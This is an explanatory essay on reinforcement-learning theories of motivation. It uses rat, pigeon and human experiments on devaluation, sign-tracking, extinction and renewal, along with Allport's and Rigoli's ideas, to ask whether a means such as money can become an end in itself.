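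A lasting dopamine response is also different from lasting desire. The mice had stopped licking when they heard the sound, so if their brains kept a trace of its importance, that trace wasn't enough to make them lick.

Later recordings in mice are evidence against the backward-looking theory. When extra rewards arrived without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and released less dopamine. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine changed. The specific model Jeong and colleagues proposed doesn't predict this difference. A temporal-difference model can produce it if it represents the animal's situation in a suitable way. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the cue is a smaller improvement over waiting. If waiting has a value of 5 instead of 0, the error at the light in the monkey example falls from 9 to 4.

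This reply saves the rule, but the rule's predictions then depend heavily on how the modeller divides time into states, and a theory is harder to refute if the modeller can choose those states after seeing the data. Schultz and colleagues left open how to make this division in their 1997 paper, and their critics and defenders still disagree about it.

### Choosing without values

Some researchers doubt that the brain usually computes values. Hayden and Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that people and animals often choose without putting a number on each option. Someone looking for a flat can pick the cheapest, or compare the flats on one feature at a time. A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without calculating the exact worth of either.

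Much of Hayden and Niv's argument concerns recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes that many neuroscientists connect with value. Some neurons there respond weakly to an option when the alternative is better and strongly when the alternative is worse. That looks more like a record of which option the animal prefers than a fixed measure of worth. Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had done. If neurons store value, two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce about the same response as one offer of 0.2 millilitres.

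The full title of their paper extends the case to "anywhere else in the brain", but they define value narrowly, as the worth of a particular item on a scale that covers everything from food to free time. They explicitly exclude value in the reinforcement-learning sense. So even if they are right, the brain might still store a value for having money.

They propose instead that the brain learns policies directly. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that stores only its tendency to take each action might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always chooses one of the best actions, but its strengths don't reflect that the fourth action was just as good, or that the second was better than the first.

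People sometimes behave as though they had lost this information. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought a reward more often, and separately which of two others brought a punishment less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. That is a mistake if they were comparing expected outcomes, but it makes sense if they had stored a tendency to choose the option that was better in its original pair.

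Hayden and Niv's main example of policy learning is the actor–critic design, in which the critic still stores values. Evidence that people store action tendencies therefore doesn't rule out a cached value for money. To do without cached values altogether, the brain would have to learn without a critic, as the REINFORCE algorithm can.

A habit could also grow from repetition alone. Suppose its strength starts at 0 and each repetition of the action moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The strength is about 0.65 after ten repetitions and about 0.88 after twenty, whether the action brought ten drops of juice or one. Something else has to choose the action at first, perhaps planning or a memory of the last few outcomes, but after enough repetitions the habit could take over.

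A person with a good short-term memory and a habit of this kind would improve with practice, much as a value learner does, so an experimenter who looked only at the improvement could easily attribute it to stored values. Hayden and Niv mention evidence that getting people to choose something can make them prefer it afterwards, which at least shows that choices can affect later choices when the reward hasn't changed.

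Rewards of different sizes would help to distinguish stored values from habits built by repetition. If someone has chosen two options equally often, the habit should be equally strong for both, but stored values should still favour the option that gave larger rewards.

### If the brain stores actions

If the brain stored actions but not values, part of the means-to-ends story would survive, because an act could outlast the purpose it once served. A man who has taken his wages to the bank every Friday for thirty years might keep doing so after he no longer needs the money. But the habit would not make him take up a new trade to earn more, or stop to pick up a coin in an unfamiliar street. Nor would it explain why Gay's miser enjoys having money or why Mill's lover of money wants it intensely.

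Much more of the story holds in the actor–critic design. The value the critic assigns to money can strengthen any act that unexpectedly produces money, including one the man has never tried before. The backward-looking theory might allow something similar, because a cue that seems to cause food becomes important enough for the animal to look for the causes of the cue. The search could then pass from food to money and from money to new ways of earning it.

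If dopamine only teaches which events go together, the man may still seek money in new ways, but he does so because money makes him think of what it buys. He would lose interest in money once he no longer wanted those things, as Yudkowsky's driver lost interest in the car keys.

Experiments by Sharpe and colleagues provide some evidence that the brain stores value this way. Rats that had learned that a tone meant food pressed a lever that produced only the tone. They had no old habit of pressing it, so a stored action can't explain why they did. Sharpe and colleagues think stored value is a better explanation than the possibility that the tone reminded the rats of food, because animals generally keep working for such a cue even after the food has lost its appeal.

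## Do animals still seek the means when the end has lost its worth?

Sharpe and colleagues drew on earlier experiments that tested whether animals still seek a means after its end has become unpleasant. The animals kept working for a cue associated with food even after the food had lost its appeal.

### Working for a light

In a test box, a hungry rat repeatedly sees a light and then gets food, until it goes to the food cup as soon as the light comes on. In its home cage, the rat then eats the same food and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After two or three such meals, it refuses the food. The rat then returns to the test box, where the experimenter has removed the food cup and added a lever. Pressing the lever only turns on the light for a moment.

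The lever is new, so the rat can't be pressing it out of habit. The light was absent when the rat fell ill, so a purely model-free learner will still value the light and learn to press the lever, while a planner will not press it.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues ran this experiment in 2005, using sugar water as the food. Rigoli (2025) reports in *On the origin of the reward function* that the rats kept pressing for the cue after the experimenters had linked the sugar water with sickness. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, which goes beyond the observation that the rats kept pressing.

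Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the test with 11 rats. A cue came on for 30 seconds, followed by three flavoured pellets. Some of the rats then got injections that made them ill just after they ate the pellets. The others got the same injections on days when they ate no pellets, so they were ill as often but still liked the food.

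In the final stage, the rats had a lever and a chain. One produced one second of the food cue, on average every other time the rat used it, and the other produced a control cue that had never become a useful signal of food. The rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and Burke and colleagues found no sign that disgust with the pellets made any difference. With so few rats, they could have missed a modest drop in effort. But the result was the same in 12 more rats, the comparison group in a study of brain damage.

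Another 12 rats in that study had damage to the basolateral amygdala, a brain region that helps attach emotional significance to events. They learned as well as the other rats to go to the food cup when the cue appeared. But they worked no harder for the food cue than for the control cue, whether or not the pellets had made them ill. It seems that a rat can learn that a light means food without the light becoming worth working for. The damage often spread into a neighbouring part of the amygdala, so the experiment doesn't show exactly which region matters.

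### A cue that recalls one particular food

A light might also attract a rat by reminding it of a particular taste. To separate this from the light's general appeal, Burke and colleagues used a variation on blocking in another five rats. They chose pellets of different flavours, such as banana and grape, that rats can tell apart but like equally.

Suppose a rat has learned that banana pellets follow one light and grape pellets follow another. The experimenters play a tone with the banana light and give banana pellets. The light already predicts everything about the food, so the rat learns nothing about the tone. They then play a hiss with the grape light, but give banana pellets. The food is as good as the rat expected, so the prediction error in value is zero and the hiss should gain no cached value. But the flavour is a surprise, so the rat can still learn that the hiss goes with banana.

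| Cue | General value | Link to banana flavour |
|---|---|---|
| Banana light | Yes | Yes |
| Tone, played with the banana light | No | No |
| Hiss, played with the grape light | No | Yes |

The rats worked about equally for the banana light and the hiss, and much less for the tone. So a cue doesn't need a cached value to be worth working for. The hiss apparently attracted the rats because it reminded them of banana pellets, much as a planner would want car keys because they lead to chocolate.

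In a related experiment, published in full in 2008, the same researchers made the food sickening. Healthy rats then stopped working for the cue linked only to a flavour. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex never worked for that cue, although they worked normally for an ordinary food cue.

An ordinary light therefore gives a rat two reasons to press. One is the light's link to a particular food, which depends on the orbitofrontal cortex and stops motivating the rat when it no longer wants that food. The other is a general appeal that doesn't depend on the food's current worth. The flavour cue result also answers the objection that Parkinson's rats might have pressed because the cue recalled the pleasant taste of sugar. If recalling a taste were enough to keep a rat working, healthy rats should have kept working for the flavour cue too.

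The orbitofrontal cortex also affects what an animal does when a cue for food appears. Healthy rats and monkeys usually respond less to the cue once they no longer want the food. According to *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Outcome Expectancies* (2011), animals with orbitofrontal damage refuse the food but respond to its cue as much as animals that still like it. This happens even if the damage comes after the animal has learned both what the cue predicts and that the food is bad. Presumably the animal knows both facts but can't combine them in time.

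So a healthy rat may stop running to the food cup when the light comes on, but press a lever to turn the light on. Which behavior an experimenter measures partly determines whether the light seems to be only a means to food.

### One step further from the food

Money is often several steps removed from anything its owner enjoys. Second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about one cue from another, can test whether that distance matters. In 1975, Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla studied how making food less appealing affects animals' responses to such cues, and Rescorla returned to the question in 1980.

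In the version Rigoli describes, a light first predicted food. A tone then predicted the light when no food was given, much as Pavlov's black square predicted the metronome. The experimenter next devalued the food by letting the animals eat their fill or by other means, such as illness. The animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone.

A purely model-free learner would have kept responding to both the light and the tone. The drop in responding to the light shows that the animals also used what they knew about the food. For some reason, that knowledge didn't affect their response to the tone.

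The theory of Daw and colleagues offers one explanation. The light is one step from the food and the tone is two, so the planner's estimate should be less certain for the tone. Planning should therefore control the response to the light more often than the response to the tone.

A mixture of the two systems would have a similar effect. Suppose the stored values are 10 for the light and 9 for the tone, and the planner's estimate for both has dropped to 0. If planning has a weight of 0.8 for the light and 0.2 for the tone, their combined values are 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, respectively. A cue further from the food could therefore end up more attractive than a nearer one, though the weights here are invented.

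A different explanation is that the animals never linked the tone to food. While they were learning about the tone, it was followed by the light and whatever excitement the light aroused, so the tone could have become attached directly to that excitement. Burke and colleagues report a similar suggestion, that second-order cues evoke a general emotional state that isn't tied to any outcome. A cached value is a simple model of such a state.

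Experiments with fear support this reading. Rats learned that a light predicted an electric shock, and then that a tone predicted the light. The experimenters then showed the light many times without the shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the tone. If they had feared the tone only as a warning of the light, they should have stopped fearing it when they stopped fearing the light. Under the temporal-difference rule, their fear of the tone would remain because they had not heard the tone in the meantime.

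The animals reacted to the tone when it sounded, but Rigoli points out that nobody had tested whether they would work to produce it after the food had lost its worth. This is a large gap in the evidence, because reacting to a signal doesn't prove that an animal wants it, as Saunders's circling rats showed.

### Did the food really lose its worth?

All these results depend on the rat knowing during the test that it no longer wants the food, and sometimes it doesn't know. In an experiment by Bernard Balleine that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full. While the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. Once pressing brought food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. They had only eaten that food when hungry, so they had to eat it on a full stomach to discover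 that they didn't want it.

Pairing the food with illness avoids this problem, because the rat eats the food again, finds it repellent and refuses it. A subtler worry is that a rat might learn to avoid the pellets in its home cage without expecting them to be bad elsewhere. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues, 2020), rats fell ill after eating pellets at home and later saw the cue for those pellets in a different box. Many responded less to the cue, so at least those rats had carried the aversion to the new box.

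Another possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that the light had come to mean food in general. Burke's rats were hungry, since the experimenters kept them at 85 per cent of their normal weight, and the illness had put them off only one kind of pellet. A planner could therefore still have a reason to turn on the light. Feeding the rats until they wanted no food of any kind would remove that reason, but it would probably also make them less willing to do anything.

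But a rat pressing in the hope of some other food should become discouraged, because none ever arrived. Instead, the preference for the food cue grew in Burke's undamaged rats over three days of testing. This is also hard to explain with the simplest cached-value account, because a temporal-difference learner should lower the light's value each time it comes on and nothing follows. The cue lasted one second in the test and 30 seconds in training, so perhaps it ended too soon for the rats to register that food had failed to arrive.

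### Rats that chase the sign

Rats differ in how strongly a cue attracts them. In a common procedure, a lever slides into the box for ten seconds and then withdraws, and food drops into a cup. The rat gets the food whatever it does, but some rats, called *sign-trackers*, go to the lever and handle it. Others, called *goal-trackers*, go to the cup and wait.

Dopamine seems to matter much more for sign-trackers than for goal-trackers. Flagel and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, measured dopamine release in both kinds of rat. As the sign-trackers learned, their dopamine response moved from the food to the lever, as the temporal-difference rule predicts. The goal-trackers' response didn't shift this way, although they learned equally well that the lever meant food. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented rats from learning to sign-track but not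 from learning to goal-track.

This fits the idea that sign-trackers store a value for the lever, while goal-trackers mainly expect food. In *Reward-Mediated, Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning Mechanisms in Pavlovian and Instrumental Tasks Are Related*, Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023) looked for the same difference in another task. They gave 20 male rats the lever procedure and then a two-stage choice task much like the game with spaceships and aliens. Rats that sign-tracked more also relied more on model-free learning from rewards in the choice task, but sign-tracking was unrelated to how much they used planning.

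If sign-trackers rely on a cached value, they should keep going to the lever after they stop wanting the food. Several experiments have found this, and a few have found the opposite. Keefer and colleagues suspected that the amount of training explained the disagreement. They trained 48 rats and tested them after 5 sessions and again after 17. Before each test, the rats ate for an hour, either the pellets that the lever predicted or ordinary chow. The experimenters then presented the lever ten times without food.

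Goal-trackers responded less after filling up on the pellets than after filling up on chow, at both stages of training. Sign-trackers showed this difference after 17 sessions but not after 5. More training made them more responsive to the food's current worth, the reverse of what one might expect from Daw's heavily trained rats.

Devaluing the pellets with illness gave a different result. The experimenters trained another 38 rats for 17 sessions and made half of them ill after they ate the pellets. Sign-trackers kept going to the lever as before, while the other rats went less. Keefer and colleagues suggest that a rat full of pellets needs little or no inference to know that it doesn't want them, whereas a rat that was ill days ago, in another place, has to work out that the lever now leads to something bad.

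The body's current state can quickly change how attractive a lever is. Dayan and Berridge discuss an experiment in which a lever's appearance came with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that they would like it.

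A cached value would have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the attraction of a cue can be model-based, even when the animal is reacting to the cue rather than choosing an action. Nibbling a lever therefore doesn't show that an animal is using a cached value. The sign-trackers that ignored their illness are still good candidates for using one, but the evidence comes from what happened after the illness.

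### Cues that people follow

Researchers can find something like sign-tracking in people by recording where they look. In *Dissociating neural learning signals in human sign- and goal-trackers*, Schad and colleagues (2020) studied 129 men as they watched a screen where cues predicted rewards that would appear in a different spot. Some men looked mostly at the cue, and others at the place where the reward would appear. Brain scans of the cue-watchers showed a signal resembling the temporal-difference error, which the researchers couldn't detect in the others. The men who watched the reward's location had a stronger signal when one event unexpectedly followed another, and a planner needs this kind of signal to learn.

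Keefer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people filled up on the reward. As in the rats with less training, this changed their goal-tracking but not their sign-tracking. But looking at something is a mild form of seeking it, and a person might look at a familiar cue without wanting it.

Other experiments test whether a cue still prompts people to act when the action no longer serves a purpose. Garofalo and Robbins (2017), in *Triggering Avoidance*, had 38 volunteers play a space game in which moving a joystick the right way prevented an unpleasantly loud noise. The volunteers then learned which background scenes came with which noises. When those scenes later appeared during the game, people tended to move the joystick in the direction that had prevented the matching noise. If a scene had come with a noise they had never been able to prevent, they squeezed the joystick harder.

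The experimenters then took away the headsets, so no noise could reach the players. Both effects of the scenes remained. But moving a joystick takes almost no effort, and people who have agreed to play a game may keep playing properly even when nothing is at stake.

With food, the result depends on how bad the food has become. Eder (2016), in *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, found that a cue stopped prompting people to seek a particular food only when the food had become repellent and they had to eat it at once. So in some cases where people seemed to follow a cue to a worthless reward, the reward may still have been worth a little, or they may have been able to put off eating it.

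### Wanting the means or repeating the act

In the experiments with joysticks and snacks, the cue prompts an action that people have already learned, whereas the rats in Parkinson's test had to learn something new to get the cue. An action learned beforehand could be routine, like the Friday trip to the bank, rather than a sign of wanting the means.

Psychologists have tried to produce pure routine in people through extensive practice. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had volunteers press buttons for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Those who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had practised for three pressed for it about as much as before. This looked similar to the behaviour of heavily trained rats.

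Later attempts to induce habits in experiments were less successful. De Wit and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments, and longer training did not make people less responsive in any of them when what they were working for lost its value.

Those failures make it risky to assume that practice alone will turn a person's purposeful action into an automatic one. But they don't show that people lack habits, since volunteers in a laboratory are usually paying attention, and a few days of button-pressing is little practice compared with years of driving to work.

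The human studies also have little bearing on whether the means itself has become attractive, because the volunteers only repeated an action they had practised. A human version of Parkinson's experiment would pair a picture with a snack, make the snack unappealing, and then see whether people would press a new button that only showed the picture.

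## Why would the means stay valuable after the reward has stopped?

Burke's rats worked for a light over three days of testing, but a miser may hoard for forty years. Such long persistence is probably the most serious problem for the cached-value account, because the rule that builds up the value of money also removes it once money stops leading to reward. Psychologists call this *extinction*. It affects conditioned reinforcers too, and according to Rigoli, animals gradually stop working for a cue that keeps appearing without the original reward.

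### How quickly the value drains away

The learner in the earlier example takes the bus to work, gets paid and buys food. After long training, the stored values are 8.1 for the bus, 9 for work and 10 for money. The discount factor γ is still 0.9 and the learning rate α still 0.5. Then the food becomes worthless, but the learner keeps buying and eating it. The first worthless meal gives an error of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, so the value of money falls by half of that, to 5.

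| Rounds since the food became worthless | Value of the bus | Value of work | Value of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |

The value of work stays at 9 in the first round because money still has its old value when the learner gets paid. The value of the bus doesn't fall until the third round. Values therefore start to fall later for earlier links, and by the second round the order has reversed, with the bus worth the most and money the least.

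This delay is only one round per link, so it can't explain forty years of hoarding. Slower learning doesn't help much to explain it either, because with a learning rate of 0.1, money would lose half its value after about seven purchases instead of one. For someone who plans, money may lose its value before any purchase.

Animals trained on chains of actions partly fit this picture. Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, taught rats to make two responses in order, each with its own signal, to earn a reward. They then extinguished only the second response. This also reduced the first response after moderate training, but not after extended training. One would expect the latter result if the rats had stored a value for the first response and had not yet learned that it no longer led to a reward. People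 showed the same change with practice when they learned one chain, but not when they learned three.

Other results fit the temporal-difference rule less well. In *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance* (1995), pigeons learned two chains of three links, and the experimenters then extinguished the last link of one chain. When the pigeons later went through both whole chains without food, they stopped responding in the first link at about the same rate in each. Under the temporal-difference rule, responding in the first link should have faded somewhat sooner in the chain whose last link had already lost its value.

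Extinction can also spread forwards. Thrailkill and Bouton's *Extinction of chained instrumental behaviors* (2015) cites their earlier finding that extinguishing the first response in a chain weakened the response that normally followed it. The temporal-difference rule passes value only backwards, so it needs some addition to explain this.

### Money that is never spent

The learner in the table discovered that money had become useless by shopping, which Gay's miser doesn't do. Suppose that holding money leads only to holding money. The current state and the next state are then the same, with the same stored value V, and no reward arrives. The rule becomes

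new V = V + α × (0 + γV − V) = V × [1 − α(1 − γ)]

With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.95. Money now loses 5 per cent of its value at each step, instead of the 50 per cent it loses when the learner spends it and gets nothing. Its value halves in about 14 steps. If γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 0.995 and the value takes about 138 steps to halve. If γ were 1, the value would never fall.

The learned value of holding money falls only because of discounting. If food is on its way, each step should bring it nearer, so with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a state worth 10 should lead to one worth a little over 11. Holding money leads only to another state worth 10, which is slightly worse than expected, so the learner lowers its estimate a little. A patient learner, which discounts later rewards very little, lowers its estimate more slowly. If each step is a year, half the value remains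 after about 14 years. With daily steps, the same yearly discount and the same learning rate per step, the value halves in about 13 years.

These figures are calculated from the rule, not measured in an experiment on hoarding. They assume that holding money is one unchanging state, the same today as it was last spring. A learner that distinguishes a small hoard from a large one would store a separate value for each. The calculation also assumes that nothing else good happens in the meantime. A real miser eats dinner and meets friends while owning the money, and a simple learner would credit some of that pleasure to owning it.

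### Motives that outlive their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea, perhaps more than ever. Similarly, a miser may have learned thrift when he was poor and keep hoarding after he becomes rich.

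Allport thought means became ends throughout life. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. A mother may at first look after an unwanted child only because she fears what the neighbours will think, yet still stand by that child decades later, when the neighbours criticise her for it. In each case the original motive explains how the present one began, but the present motive is what drives the behaviour now.

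He conceded that extinction was a difficulty, since a dog stops salivating at a bell unless food sometimes follows. But he thought that a single accident or bereavement could leave a person with a lifelong phobia, even without further shocks.

Allport still had to explain what sustains such a motive. He expected behaviourists to prefer an explanation based on bodily drives and conditioning, which they thought had a secure basis in physiology. They could say, for example, that an angler in the city wants to go fishing on a warm June day because earlier trips took place in similar weather. Allport objected that this made people's interests depend on chance stimuli. He also replied that nobody understood the physiology of conditioning any better than that of his independent motives, which may have been fair in 1937 but doesn't explain how those motives are sustained.

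The psychologist William McDougall had already raised a different objection to an earlier version of the idea. He argued that if practising a means turns it into a motive, walking and getting dressed should be among people's strongest passions. Yudkowsky's remark about car doors makes much the same point.

Allport answered that only unfinished things motivate. A child who is learning to walk will walk for its own sake, but once walking is automatic, it only serves other purposes. Nobody finishes with art or science, so they can hold a person's interest for life. A hoard might keep its appeal in the same way, since there is always more money to add. But Allport's answer seems to imply that a miser with a target would lose interest on reaching it. It also doesn't explain why a person pursues one unfinished project and not another.

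### Failures that the learner never meets

Temporal-difference learning can explain some of Allport's cases without any added mechanism, because it corrects a stored value only through experience. The banker no longer goes to sea, so the sea keeps the value it acquired when he earned his wages there. Someone who avoids trains after one accident never has the uneventful journeys that would correct the fear.

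However, a value that the learner never updates stays the same, so the rule doesn't explain why the banker's longing should increase over the years. Perhaps he simply enjoyed the sea, in which case it always brought a reward of its own.

As evidence from animals, Allport cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and often still performed it after they were full. Like Balleine's full rats, they may not yet have learned that the food was worth less to them when they weren't hungry, so their persistence doesn't necessarily show a new motive.

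A learner can also give up before a value has disappeared. Suppose staying at home is worth 3 and the learner in the table always chooses the option with the higher value. It will catch the bus for six more rounds, until the bus is worth 2.78. It will then stay at home, and the value of the bus will remain at 2.78 because the learner no longer catches it. If home later became less pleasant and its value fell to 2, the learner would catch the bus again, although work still led to nothing. This would look like a relapse, but after one more round the bus would be worth less than 2 and the learner would go back to staying at home.

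### When the means still pays now and then

Money that seems useless may still buy something occasionally. Suppose it buys good food every fifth time and nothing otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.5, its stored value rises to about 5.2 after each success, falls to about 0.3 before the next one, and averages 2. The learner stays modestly attached to the money for as long as this continues, but the money is still a means because its stored value is, on average, an accurate estimate of the reward it brings. Real money can usually buy things at any time, so this explanation is hard to rule out for an actual miser.

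Occasional rewards during extinction can also slow later recovery. *The effect of gradual extinction training* describes an experiment in which rodents received some rewards during extinction. When the cue regularly predicted food again, they relearned more slowly than animals that had gone through ordinary extinction. One explanation is that animals also learn how one trial predicts the next. In the original training, food on one trial meant food on the next. After occasional rewards, it no longer did, so one reward gave the animals less reason to expect another. A learner with one stored value for the cue can't represent this, because the value doesn't record whether the last trial brought food. It would need separate states for trials that follow food and trials that don't.

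### Extinction that stays in one place

Animals seem to keep much of what they learned after extinction, whereas the temporal-difference rule reverses the learning until nothing is left. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton compares an extinguished signal to an ambiguous word. The animal has stored a second meaning, "no food", alongside the first, and the situation determines which one applies.

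The main evidence is *renewal*, the return of an extinguished response when the animal moves to a different place. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (2011), Bouton, Todd and colleagues trained 32 hungry rats to press a lever for food over five daily sessions. They used two kinds of box, which differed in walls, floor and smell. The rats then had four half-hour sessions in which pressing brought no food. Half the rats had these sessions in the training box and half in the other box. Finally, every rat spent ten minutes in each box, still without food.

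Rats that had stopped pressing in the second box pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to the first. Rats that had learned and stopped in the same box pressed 67 per cent more when they moved to the other one. Every rat in both groups pressed more outside the box where it had stopped. In a second experiment, rats given twelve sessions of extinction instead of four pressed less overall, but the increase when they moved to another box was no weaker.

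A simple table of stored values can't reproduce all of this. If the learner stores one value for pressing the lever, extinction lowers it in every box, so the pressing shouldn't return when the box changes. If it stores a separate value for each box, extinction in the second box leaves the first value untouched, which explains the tenfold increase. But then the rats that learned and stopped in the first box shouldn't have pressed in the second, where they had never earned anything. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) argues more generally that temporal-difference models can't produce renewal because they treat extinction as unlearning. It keeps the temporal-difference rule but adds a process that recognises which situation the learner is in.

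That process must somehow distinguish one situation from another. Based on experiments with seven pigeons, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* that the birds also learn which situations count as different. If so, listing the differences between two rooms is not enough to predict where an old response will return.

The passage of time can have a similar effect to a change of place. In *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues also discuss *spontaneous recovery*, in which a response returns after a delay, and *reinstatement*, in which it returns after the animal receives the reward again without the signal. But these experiments mostly concern responses to food or danger, and Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether a conditioned reinforcer regains its appeal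 in the same way.

Even if it does, renewal would better explain a miser who lost interest in money and then relapsed than one who never stopped hoarding. A change of place can also weaken an old habit. In an experiment described in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, rats practiced pressing a lever a little in one box and much more in another. After the food lost its value, they kept pressing out of habit in the second box but not in the first. Trott, in *Renewal of an Extinguished Behavior in the Context of a Preceding Response*, reports that a new place directly affects the earlier action in a chain, whereas the later action seems to depend only on how much of the earlier one preceded it. For someone who earns and then spends, a move might therefore disturb the earning more than the spending.

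### A value that turns into a reward

The remaining proposal, which Rigoli suggests, is that the learner copies the stored value into its reward function. Suppose holding money now brings a reward of 1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, a value of 10 gives an error of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, so the value never fades, however long the miser keeps the money and whatever happens to the price of food. This would produce the permanent motive Allport described. But the temporal-difference rule changes only values, not rewards, so something else would have to do the copying.

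Extinction is a problem for this proposal. If a light had become rewarding in itself, a rat should keep working for it after the food stops, but Rigoli reports that such cues lose their power. So if the value is copied, later experience must be able to erase the copy, at least in these animals. Rigoli suggests that people's acquired ends may last longer, because people mostly form their ethical values when young and keep them as adults. That is weak evidence for copying, since most adults still live among people who reward those values with approval.

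## Does a stored value make something an end?

Whether a brain can copy a stored value into its reward function depends on how brains work. People who agree about what happens in the rat's brain can still disagree about whether the rat then wants the light for its own sake, or the miser the money, because they may mean different things by "for its own sake".

### A forecast that has gone wrong

The simplest answer is that a stored value never makes anything an end, because it is only a forecast of reward. In the example of work, money and food, eating brings a reward of 10, and money has a stored value of 10, which forecasts that reward. If the food becomes worthless, money's stored value is wrong because the reward it forecasts will not come. The reward for eating could not be wrong in this way, because it was not a forecast.

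On this view, a learner that keeps seeking money after it has become useless is like a driver whose old map shows a bridge that has since collapsed. The driver heads for the bridge because he wants to cross the river, not because he wants the bridge for itself.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the distinction precise by assigning utility, Yudkowsky's measure of how good something is, to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Suppose the sick sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and her chance of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving her penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3. The 0.9 comes entirely from the utility of her survival and a belief about what penicillin does.

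Utilities and expected utilities are both numbers, but they measure different things, as temperatures and wind speeds do. Yudkowsky compares confusing utilities with expected utilities to a type error, the fault that stops a computer program when it receives the wrong kind of data. Calling money an end because it has a high stored value would be the same mistake.

Means do not appear in the simplest version of Yudkowsky's planner, where every action leads directly to an outcome. Planners use means only as shortcuts, and a good planner drops a shortcut when it fails. For example, getting into a car can be a step toward buying chocolate, but it doesn't help someone who gets in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

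That account of what stored values are for is convincing, but it is less helpful for understanding a creature that doesn't drop them. An engineer writes a computer program's reward function, so anyone can look up which numbers are rewards and which are forecasts. A rat has no written reward function, so researchers have to infer one from its behavior.

Even in a program, the numbers mean little by themselves. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the behaviour it makes preferable. A rat with an uncorrected value for a light may behave exactly like a rat that finds the light rewarding, until the value fades. The definition of value isn't enough to determine which rat we are observing.

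### Rigoli's second step

Rigoli accepts the distinction between reward and value but argues that a number can pass from one to the other. He describes a planner that predicts the outcomes of its actions and looks up the reward of each in its reward function. Suppose someone believes that opening the fridge has a 0.9 probability of leading to a chocolate bar. The bar has a reward of 10 and the fridge a reward of 0, so opening the fridge has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, all of which comes from the chocolate. Rigoli counts an outcome as an end if its own reward isn't zero.

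A new end then forms in two steps. First, a light that comes before food gains a cached value through model-free learning. Later, when the animal decides what to do, that cached value enters the reward function.

Suppose a rat knows that pressing a lever turns on a light, and that the food paired with the light is now worth 0. If the light has no reward value of its own, a planner will value pressing at 0. If the light's cached value has entered the reward function as, say, 4, the planner will value pressing at 4, whatever has happened to the food. Parkinson's rats pressed for a light after the food paired with it had made them ill, which Rigoli takes as evidence of both steps.

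One objection is that cached values, by definition, can't enter a reward function, but Rigoli replies that this is too strict. If a reward function can change through learning, something has to supply the new numbers. A cached value is a natural candidate because it is stored for the light itself, without any link to food. Planning couldn't supply the number because it works by tracing such links.

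This answers the argument from definition. "Reward" and "value" name roles, and a number could move from one role to the other. But Parkinson's result doesn't show that this happened. An actor–critic learner would also learn to press the lever, because the light raises the reward it expects, and it could do so without a planner or any change in its reward function. The rats' behaviour is good evidence for the first step but little evidence for the second.

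An experiment could separate the two explanations. A rat explores a maze and finds a light in the left arm before the light means anything to it. In another box, the light comes before food, and later the food makes the rat ill. If the light has entered the rat's reward function, a rat that plans should turn left as soon as it returns to the maze. A rat with only cached values should have no preference, because it has not been in the left arm since the light became valuable.

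Rigoli lists several other gaps. Rats often keep performing a well-practised action after devaluation, but nobody has tested whether long training also makes their desire for a cue persist. Researchers also don't know which parts of the brain treat a cue as an end, or whether money is especially attractive because it comes before so many kinds of reward.

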